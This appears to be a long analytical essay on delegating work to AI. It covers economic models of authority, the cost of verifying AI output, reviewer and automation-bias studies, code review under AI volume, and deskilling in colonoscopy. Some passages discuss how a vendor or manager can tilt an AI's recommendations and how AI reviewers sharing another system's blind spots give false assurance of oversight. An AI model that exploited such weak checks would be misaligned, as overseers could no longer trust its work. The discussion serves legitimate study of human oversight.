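The model helps interpret the analyst's forty signatures without a reversal. A boss reverses a proposal when she is informed and the subordinate's favourite differs from hers, so she reverses a share E(1 − a) of his proposals. In the last row of the table that share is about 1.5%, which gives a 56% chance of forty proposals without a reversal. In the first row the share is 8.2% and the chance is 3%.

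This makes the analyst's record look bad, but how bad depends on how many drafts deserved reversal. If only one in a hundred did, a reviewer who was informed about 82% of the drafts would still have no overrides 72% of the time. To tell whether its analyst is in control, a fund needs to know how many drafts she should have overridden as well as how many she did. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting overrides also misses the proposals subordinates never make because they expect the boss to reject them. They suggest also finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. At the pension fund, committee members now take their questions to the AI system.

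### When the subordinate is a machine

Aghion and Tirole also let the subordinate choose how hard to work. He tries harder when the boss interferes less, so they conclude that firms should slightly overload their managers to leave them less time to interfere. Managers sometimes use this argument to justify a hands-off style, and it has some force when the subordinates are people. It fails for AI, which doesn't need encouragement to work hard.

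Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the model around a firm that employs a person and also has an AI system, so the effort that matters is now the person's. The system finds the firm's best option with probability q. In a simple case, the person has the last word and turns to the system only when she has learned nothing herself. If she and the firm each get 80% of the full benefit from the other's favourite option, she learns the answer herself with probability 1 − 0.8q.

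| AI finds the answer (q) | Human finds it herself | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 68% | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 24% | 0.91 |

A mediocre system leaves the firm worse off than no system, because the firm loses more from the person's reduced effort than it gains from the system's help. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI to keep its staff attentive. It is hard to imagine a manager defending that choice to a board, and the case for it disappears once the system is good enough. The 100% in the first row is an artefact of the simple cost formula.

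Final authority has some value in this model, because people work harder on decisions they can settle. If the firm gave that authority to an AI system with q at 0.95, the person would learn the answer only 5% of the time, compared with 24% when the decision is hers.

### Controlling the menu

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss loses control because she doesn't know enough. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes voters who know exactly what they are voting on and can still lose nearly all control. In its typical case, a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and the voters can only say yes or no. If they say no, a fallback budget set by law applies.

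Suppose a single decider wants to spend 50, and spending will be 20 if she rejects the proposed budget. She judges any budget by its distance from 50, so she will accept anything up to 80, since 20 and 80 are both 30 away. A proposer who wants 90 therefore proposes 80 and gets it. The decider has acted rationally, but she is exactly as well off as if no budget had been proposed.

The most an approver will accept is twice her ideal minus the fallback. If her ideal is 50, a fallback of 40 would limit the proposer to 60. With a fallback of 0, she would accept anything up to 100, so a proposer who wants 90 would get all of it. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that zero-base budgeting, which makes every public programme justify its budget from nothing, might strengthen the agencies it was supposed to discipline, because legislators would approve almost any budget for a programme they could not bear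 to lose.

The power of a person who approves an AI's work depends on what happens if she refuses. While a pension fund still employs three people who can write a memo, refusing the AI's draft delays the memo by a few days. After those people have left, refusing may mean having no memo. Her veto then gives her less power, even though the rule granting it has not changed and the AI's drafts are no worse. A firm that wants its approvers to be able to refuse has to keep paying for an alternative it hopes not to use, and I expect its finance department would soon try to cut that spending.

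In the model, only one party can make a proposal, and it gets one attempt. The analyst can ask for another draft within minutes, which is an improvement on a referendum. Being able to ask again may help a committee less. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another, adapting each to what earlier votes have left in place. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, such as dividing money, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was. That result concerns several voters who want different things, so it could apply to the fund's investment committee but not to an analyst deciding alone.

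### A proposer that need not want anything

The superintendent wants a bigger budget, but an AI system may not want anything. A well-aligned one might propose 50, and the analyst would get exactly what she wanted with no effort.

But both models need only a proposer whose suggestions lean in some direction, and a system's suggestions can lean even if it has no wishes. Its developer's training may have made it cautious, or the fund's head of sales may have told it to favour large, well-known companies because clients like them. The number that represents the proposer's wishes is then a setting that someone other than the analyst controls. If that person moves it from 50 to 90, the analyst's veto won't restore 50 but will only stop the system at 80.

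Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how much the buyer of an AI system can change what it recommends. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that a system can realistically produce, given how its vendor trained it. The buyer can write instructions for the system, and its employees can phrase their questions carefully, but neither undoes the training.

Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The factory can continue production and monitor the levels, or halt until it finds the source. In each dilemma, one option matched the values that vendors say they train into their models, such as safety and honesty, while the other served a legitimate business aim. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral wording,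 and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competitors. A model "reversed" if it favoured the option that matched the vendors' values with neutral wording but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the vendor-type option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before post-training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
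| Llama 3.1 8B, after post-training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Post-training is the stage in which a developer teaches a raw model to follow instructions and behave as intended. The two Llama rows are for the same underlying model, so post-training explains the difference between them. The choice of vendor also mattered. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5-mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. Neither model reversed on physical safety or honesty.

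Park explains the rigidity with a measure of how far a model's choices must shift to reach an even split. If the model initially chooses an option with probability p, the minimum shift is ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))). This is 0.51 for a model that chooses the option 90% of the time and about three times as large, 1.61, for one that chooses it 99% of the time.

In a separate test, the two Llama versions ranked five groups with competing claims on a company. The raw model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After post-training, those figures were 28% and 42%. The rankings were almost as lopsided overall as before, so post-training had replaced one set of priorities with another. A company using the model would have no easy way to know which priorities it had.

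The study tested only small models, four in all, and the raw Llama model chose almost at random, so its many reversals show randomness at least as much as flexibility. A manager with a real reason to keep the factory open would also offer more than a sentence about bankruptcy. Many people would be glad that an AI system won't recommend selling doubtful food because competitors are doing well, and here the vendor's influence over the company may protect the public. The manager can also still ignore the recommendation. Park's evidence is about the recommendations she receives, which matter most when she rarely looks beyond them.

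### The comparison with human experts

People have always relied on experts they cannot check. Patients consent to operations they could not evaluate, and ministers sign regulations that engineers wrote. Hill notes that well before generative AI, executives could commit their organisations on the basis of work they had not examined. If a patient is still in charge of her treatment, an analyst who only approves her memos might still be in charge of them.

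The best defence of the arrangement is that patients and ministers also rely on experts. It is partly right, because they keep control by setting goals, dismissing experts who fail them, getting second opinions, looking at track records and choosing when to intervene. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a boss who chooses not to intervene in small matters from one who approves everything because she is uninformed. With 80 days a year for checking, the analyst could likewise spend ten days on each of the eight largest investments and approve the rest unchecked, rather than spend two days on each of forty memos.

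Setting goals for an expert still works fairly well when the expert is an AI. The fund can tell a system in ordinary language that it wants steady pensions rather than spectacular returns. Human experts often guess what a client forgot to mention. Current AI systems can too, but Park's results suggest that they fill some of the gaps with the vendor's priorities.

The power to dismiss carries over less well. Cancelling a subscription is easier than firing a colleague, but the threat of cancellation may not make a system any more careful. Ng and Ng point out in *Human in the loop* that a human who prepares a piece of work answers for it and can explain how she reached a figure. The machine suffers no consequence if the figure is wrong, and the explanation it generates may not describe what it did. The vendor fears losing customers, but one pension fund is a small part of its business. Leaving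 may also get harder with time. Park suggests that companies will hand their most contentious decisions to AI because its fixed answers end arguments, and may then forget how to settle such arguments themselves.

AI has made competing advice much cheaper. The value of a second AI opinion depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong together 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong together 6.4% of the time. Hill warns that different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing, so a committee with five AI advisers could have little more than one opinion. Two doctors are rarely near-copies of each other, though human experts also share textbooks and fashions.

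Track records carry over best, and they can make AI easier to control than people. A surgeon needs years to build up a few hundred operations, while a fund can quickly test a system on a thousand past investments. The test is valid only if the system did not learn the outcomes in training. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) proposes that an organisation should base AI's authority on its externally validated record, not its stated confidence, and keep revising that authority. The final decision is a weighted average of the recommendations from the AI and a trusted older method. If the AI recommends putting 60% of the fund in shares, the older method recommends 40%, and the AI's record gives it a weight of 0.25, the fund puts in 45%.

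In Dixon's simulations, a policy that kept adjusting the weight did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI's quality was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly returned to the older method did better. Some decisions have no midpoint; for example, a fund cannot buy 45% of a takeover. A track record is also weak evidence about rare events, and it may no longer apply after the vendor updates the model.

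These controls mostly belong to whoever buys and configures the system. The fund can set goals, change supplier, pay for a second opinion and keep the record, so it may control its AI about as well as it once controlled its analysts. The analyst who signs may have none of these powers, but her name will be on the memo if it loses money. The Straits Times cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for such people, the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest human may absorb the blame when a complex automated system fails.

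## Why humans often cannot check machine output

The analyst could sign with a clear conscience if she knew that each draft was right. To know that, she would have to verify it, which means checking both whether it is correct and whether it does what was wanted. Verification takes seconds for some kinds of work, but for others it takes longer than redoing the job.

### Easy and hard checks

A sudoku that took an hour to solve takes a minute to check, since the checker only has to look for repeated digits. Code can be similar if programmers have written tests for everything a program should do, because they can run the tests on an AI-written version and accept it if it passes. In both cases somebody has stated in advance what counts as right, and checking takes much less work than finding the answer.

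Few programs have tests complete enough to show that they work correctly. Long programs are also hard to check by reading, because a fault may come from two parts that each look fine and are thousands of lines apart. A strategy is even harder to check, because a firm never learns how the strategies it rejected would have turned out. People can look for mistakes in the reasoning behind a forecast, but they can't check the forecast itself until its date arrives.

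The worst mistake in a diagnosis or treatment plan may be an omission. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on cases that general doctors had sent to specialists for advice. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor can look up a drug that the AI recommended, but she has to work through the case herself to notice a test that it left out. An analyst has the same problem when checking a memo that fails to mention a lawsuit.

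### The price of a check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs to verify the result. In the simple version of their model, automating a task costs i / K, where i is how hard the task is for a machine and K combines computing power with usable knowledge. Firms automate when this is less than w, the wage of a person who could do the task. Verifying the result costs

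w × t / S

where t is the time before a mistake comes to light and S is the checker's experience. Firms can afford to verify when this is less than B, their verification budget. The two comparisons divide all work into four zones.

| | Verifying costs less than the budget | Verifying costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Automating costs less than the wage | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and nobody can afford to check it |
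| Automating costs more than the wage | Human artisan zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and nobody can afford to check it |

Suppose that w is $100, S is 10 and B is $500, with t measured in days. Verification then costs $10 for each day that a mistake could stay hidden. Checking for a spreadsheet error that would show up the next day costs $10, but checking a five-year investment costs $18,250, far over the $500 budget. Checking the investment costs this much even if reading the memo takes an afternoon, because Catalini and his co-authors count all the time that the checker is responsible for an undiscovered mistake.

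More experienced checkers work faster but charge more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but charges three times as much per hour, the cost of verification rises from $10 to $15 a day.

The model's main prediction is that the "measurability gap" will widen. This gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the invented example below, people can afford to verify half of all tasks, and how hard a task is to verify is unrelated to how hard it is to automate.

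| Computing power and knowledge (K) | AI can do cheaply | People can afford to verify | Gap | AI does, nobody can afford to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 50% | −10 points | 20% |
| Doubled | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 40% |
| Quadrupled | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |

The last column is the most worrying, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the first row, where the gap is negative, AI already does a fifth of all tasks with no affordable way to check the results. Firms may use AI for these tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the hidden damage.

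The three economists assumed much of this. They chose the cost formulas and took the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given. They prove that AI's share of tasks approaches 100% while the verifiable share stays limited, but this follows almost immediately from including K in only one of the formulas. Better tools for inspecting AI's work would reduce t and could narrow the gap, so they recommend investing in them. They also expect the supply of experienced checkers to shrink. The model states the problem clearly, but evidence is needed to establish whether producing work really gets cheaper faster than checking it.

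### When workers stop checking

Employees may also skip checks that their firm could afford. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and accept the result unchecked. She weighs her effort against her own stake in success, which is usually smaller than the firm's.

In one numerical illustration, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to her, so she loses an average of 14 × 0.10, or 1.40, units if she accepts the AI's work unchecked. If doing the task herself takes 1.35 units of effort, she does it. A slightly slower colleague, who would need 1.45 units, gives it to the AI. If both workers are bad at finding the AI's errors, the colleague doesn't check its work, and his success rate drops from 75% to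 65% because of a tiny difference in speed. Success rather than failure is worth 26 units to the firm, so it loses 2.6 on average, while it values his saved effort at only about 0.4.

Better AI can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, a worker loses only 0.70 by accepting its work, so people who need as little as 0.8 units of effort to do the task also stop doing it themselves. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

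These are sudden switches from doing the work to accepting the AI's. Among people who have already handed the work over, checking declines gradually with ability in the main model. A sudden switch from careful checking to none requires different assumptions, for example that a little checking finds almost nothing, as when someone reads two pages of a long program. Huang and colleagues use one formula for this case in which, for a worker who would need 2.5 units of effort to do the task herself, thorough checking takes 1 unit and yields a benefit of 2.8 units times the share of errors she catches. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if she catches more than 1 / 2.8, or 35.7%, of the errors. She checks as hard as she can if she would catch 36.2%, but accepts everything if she would catch 35.6%.

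The exact numbers come from the chosen formulas, and Huang and his co-authors use real data only to illustrate the model. They also assume that workers never reject a correct output. In their X-ray data, clinicians overrode a correct AI diagnosis in 4.9% of cases, which the researchers excluded. Such overrides matter more as AI gets more accurate.

### When a reviewer does harm

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of an AI system's errors but also wrongly flags 10% of its correct outputs. She replaces everything she flags, and 80% of her replacements are right. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors she catches, f the share of correct outputs she wrongly flags and r the share of her replacements that are right, then

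change in accuracy = e × c × r − (1 − e) × f × (1 − r)

The first term is the errors she fixes. The second is the correct outputs she spoils. The table applies the formula to 1,000 outputs.

| AI error rate | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | 16 | +8.0 points |
| 5% | 24 | 19 | +0.5 points |
| 4% | 19.2 | 19.2 | 0 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 19.8 | −1.5 points |

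The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Better AI leaves her fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct work to spoil, so a reviewer who was very useful when the system made many errors becomes harmful once its error rate falls below 4%. Her firm might not notice, because she still catches 60% of the errors and can point to each one she caught.

A sensible reviewer would adapt by flagging fewer outputs. At an error rate of 1%, she helps if she wrongly flags fewer than about 2.4% of correct outputs and still catches 60% of the errors. This is hard because the errors a good system still makes probably look right.

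The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. At 1%, the reviewer is still worth having if the errors she fixes do more than about four times as much harm as the ones she introduces. That might be true of someone who checks drug doses for fatal mistakes and ignores everything else. A firm can also send the outputs she flags to a second person instead of letting her replace them.

### What experiments find

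In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results, mostly from before generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises that this depended on which was stronger. The combination did 0.46 better than humans alone where humans were stronger. Where the AI was stronger, adding a human made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone, as the reviewer arithmetic would suggest.

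*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same three researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, so much better AI has not removed the problem. Combinations did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across very different experiments.

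Trials with doctors show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to a language model, diagnosed written cases. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI system each assessed a case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and sources and decided whether to change their own.

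| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

In the second trial, the difference between clinicians with AI and AI alone could be due to chance. The last figure in the table comes from adding up counts that Chanda and colleagues report for 736 decisions. As reviewers, the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the system was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. They still did much better than they would have without the AI, though the AI alone would have done somewhat better than the two together.

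Doctors can still contribute useful knowledge that AI misses. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. AI improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI per case and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the plans they wrote and the AI as they had used it.

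These were all written cases, and a doctor who can see and question the patient has information the AI lacks. The results apply best to work where the human and the machine read the same documents, as the analyst and her AI system do.

### Accepting too much and overriding too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other forty were wrong.

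| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was bad, although they could see their usual images. The experiment measures how people respond to bad advice. A real product that was wrong three times in ten would probably lose radiologists' trust.

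Citations can make bad advice more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, some doctors answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the AI. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought the AI's citations didn't support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did. The numbers are small, and harder questions may have both produced the misleading citations and made doctors doubt their own answers.

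In a 2021 study described in Communications of the ACM, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Accepting more of the AI's answers can still raise average accuracy when the AI is usually right, which may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in experiments that included AI explanations.

People also make the opposite mistake, unwarranted override, when they replace a correct recommendation with a worse decision of their own. Interviewed for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring described two experiments with classification tools, which estimate, for example, how likely a statement is to be true. Fact-checkers sometimes overrode the tool even when its estimate was 95% certain, and in such cases they did worse than the tool alone. The main reason was that they were overconfident in their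 own information.

In the other experiment, more than 225 radiologists used a tool that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, it didn't improve their accuracy, though it helped when its predictions were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist is 80% sure of a diagnosis and the tool gives it an 80% probability for the same reasons, she should remain about 80% sure. If she treated the two as independent, she would become 94% sure.

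In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people override good systems partly because they want to contribute. Simply approving the machine's answer feels wrong to a person who is legally responsible for it. A firm that judges reviewers by how many changes they make would encourage even more overrides.

The same person can accept a wrong answer because it is well written and reject a right one because it is surprising. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may reduce the first mistake but increase the second, because they will flag more correct outputs as well as more errors. More promising remedies make people think before they see the answer, or slow them down. In an experiment with 200 people reported in Communications of the ACM, devices such as a checklist or a timer led to better decisions than explanations did when the AI was deliberately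 made to give wrong answers. Participants disliked these devices, and firms that bought AI to save time may dislike them too.

### Code review after output doubled

Programmers have long checked one another's work. Before a change joins the main code, its author submits it as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their pull requests within a year by using AI. The number had roughly doubled by the tenth month, and by the end of the study AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

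The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment, both before and after. Since the total had tripled, reviewers were giving about three times as many of these silent approvals, which look just like the analyst's signatures.

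Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Reversals per developer grew 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices that it broke something. They may not notice a security hole for years, and code that nobody on the team understands causes no trouble until somebody has to change it. The lost human comments may also never have caught much, or the AI reviewers may have caught as much. The data are not enough to decide between these explanations, but they show the imbalance between producing and checking that Catalini and colleagues assume.

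Other evidence suggests this company is not unusual. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that AI-written changes were less likely than others to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the changes by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of changes from people who run fleets of AI agents.

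### Proofs that a computer can check

If people can't keep up, perhaps machines can do the checking. The strongest case is mathematics, where a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program then confirms that every step follows from the ones before. The Xena Project, which promotes this kind of mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI had released in October, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code.

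A person would need years to read a proof of 250,000 pages. But if someone wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, a mathematician who trusted the checker would need to read only the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions.

When a computer checks a formal proof, it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original question. Suppose a firm asks for a program that sorts a list, and its formal requirement is that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the firm forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. A mathematician can make a similar mistake by writing a definition that nothing satisfies. Any claim about all even prime numbers above 10 is easy to prove, because there are none. Somebody who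 knows the subject must therefore compare the formal statement with the original question and judge whether the result is interesting.

This solves the problem for mathematics and some software. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, it cuts the time before a mistake comes to light from years to minutes. It can't check most reasoning work, because nobody can state formally what makes a merger wise or a diagnosis complete. The analyst could have a computer check the arithmetic in her memo, but not whether 7% growth is realistic.

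### AI that checks AI

An AI reviewer can read everything and doesn't get tired. Suppose, in the same formula, that it catches 60% of another system's errors, wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs and is right in 95% of its replacements. At an error rate of 1%, it adds about 0.5 points of accuracy, whereas the human reviewer subtracted 1.5.

It may not catch 60%, though, if it has the same blind spots as the system it reviews. If it catches only 10%, the gain shrinks to about 0.05 points, but the firm still believes that a second system has checked everything. Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion for this reason. Their model includes a large penalty for shared errors, which they assumed rather than measured.

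In medical tests by Wu and colleagues, AI models reviewed or combined one another's treatment advice. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, which suggests that different companies' models make partly different mistakes. Adding models didn't always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. A buyer should choose a reviewer from another company and test it on known errors, rather than assume that two systems are safer than one.

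When AI reviews code, people still have to decide whether to believe its comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid. One described either looking at the code and reaching his own conclusion or asking the AI follow-up questions. Asking the AI is quicker, but it mostly tests whether the AI can defend its comment. Of those surveyed, 79% used AI to understand the pull request or guide their review, so the same tool may shape both the criticism and the developer's judgement of it.

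### Sampling and judging by results

A firm that can't check everything can still check a random sample thoroughly. In their own study, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, and checked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. Sampling works well for common errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one error. But if 1% are wrong, a checker needs to examine 299 outputs for a 95% chance of finding an error. At that rate, the analyst who examines ten of her forty memos has about a 10% chance. Even if 30 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

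Sampling also leaves most individual errors in place, so it suits work in which one mistake does little harm. Firms can do better by choosing which cases to check. Moehring's results suggest leaving cases to the tool when it is very confident, and In-Mind proposes systems that call in a person when the AI is unsure or the person is known to be good at that kind of case. Both approaches depend on the AI's confidence being accurate, since a confident mistake would never reach a human. Checking a small random sample of the confident cases would help test that accuracy. Approvals alone don't show how many errors reviewers catch, so managers can also plant known errors to measure this.

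The remaining option is to ignore how the AI reached its answer and check the outcome. This takes little effort and works even when nobody understands the output. When work is slow and its results are uncertain, though, luck makes skill hard to detect. Suppose the AI's investment recommendations beat the market 55% of the time, while random choices would do so half the time. The pension fund would need about 800 recommendations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the AI from chance at the usual standard of evidence. At forty a year, that would take 20 years, and the supplier will have replaced the model many times by then.

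Results can also look good for a while and then suddenly turn bad. Catalini and colleagues cite the American property company Zillow, whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes until the company's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, collapsed in 2021. Judging a machine by its results works best when the results come quickly, often and one at a time. A supermarket that uses AI to forecast the next day's bread sales finds out every evening how wrong the forecast was, without anyone there needing to understand it.

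## How people lose the skill to check

Most firms learn their results more slowly than a supermarket selling bread, so they need people who can judge a machine's work before acting on it. The pension fund's analyst learned to judge investment memos by writing them for twelve years. If AI writes every memo, her successor will have to learn some other way, and the analyst may get out of practice. Both problems are examples of deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that builds and maintains it.

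### Where experts come from

A profession gains experts when juniors become good enough and loses them when experts retire. Juniors improve mainly by doing routine work, such as building the spreadsheet behind somebody else's memo. Firms rarely had to pay separately for this training, because they needed the spreadsheet anyway. Once AI builds it for less, they have little reason to hire the junior, and a firm that trains one regardless may lose her to a competitor. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop.

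In their equation, slightly simplified, the stock of expertise (S) changes each year by

a × E^g × (M + sP)^(1 − g) − dS

Here E is the time spent studying, M the time spent on routine work and P the time spent on simulated practice. An hour of simulation teaches s times as much as an hour of real work, where s is between 0 and 1. The importance of theory is g, also between 0 and 1. The speed of learning is a, and d is the share of expertise lost each year. The equation multiplies study by practice, so people who never practise gain no expertise, however long they study.

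The table shows an invented profession of 1,000 experts. Each year 5% of them retire, and at first 50 juniors finish five years of training and replace them. In year 1 firms start hiring either half as many juniors or none.

| End of year | Experts if hiring halves | Experts if hiring stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 975 | 950 |
| 8 | 929 | 857 |
| 10 | 887 | 774 |

For the first five years the number of experts doesn't fall, because the juniors hired earlier are still finishing their training. Even after ten years of halved recruitment, the profession has lost only 11% of its experts. But even if firms then go back to hiring as many juniors as before, the number of experts keeps falling for another five years, to about 799, until the new recruits are trained.

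Suppose the amount of AI work that needs checking also grows by 20% a year. By year 10 it is 6.2 times as large, and each remaining expert in the profession that halved its hiring has seven times as much to check. Nearly all of that increase comes from the growth in AI's output. Hiring fewer juniors adds little to it in the first decade, which is one reason firms may ignore the effect.

Experts can also help to replace themselves. When the analyst corrects a draft, her employer or the AI vendor can save the correction and train the next model on it. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. An expert who refuses gains little, because somebody with similar knowledge will probably do it for pay. Catalini and colleagues expect the curse to worsen the shortage of checkers, since it lets AI take on more work. But the corrections could also ease the shortage, because a model trained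 on them should make fewer of the mistakes the analyst corrects.

### Experienced people who get out of practice

The best-known measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

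The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is alarming if AI caused it. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. The doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The later patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate, not lowered it.

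A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
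|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. This is only partly reassuring. AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error for the experienced doctors also includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* rates the Polish result as a "signal", a finding that still needs a proper test, which seems right.

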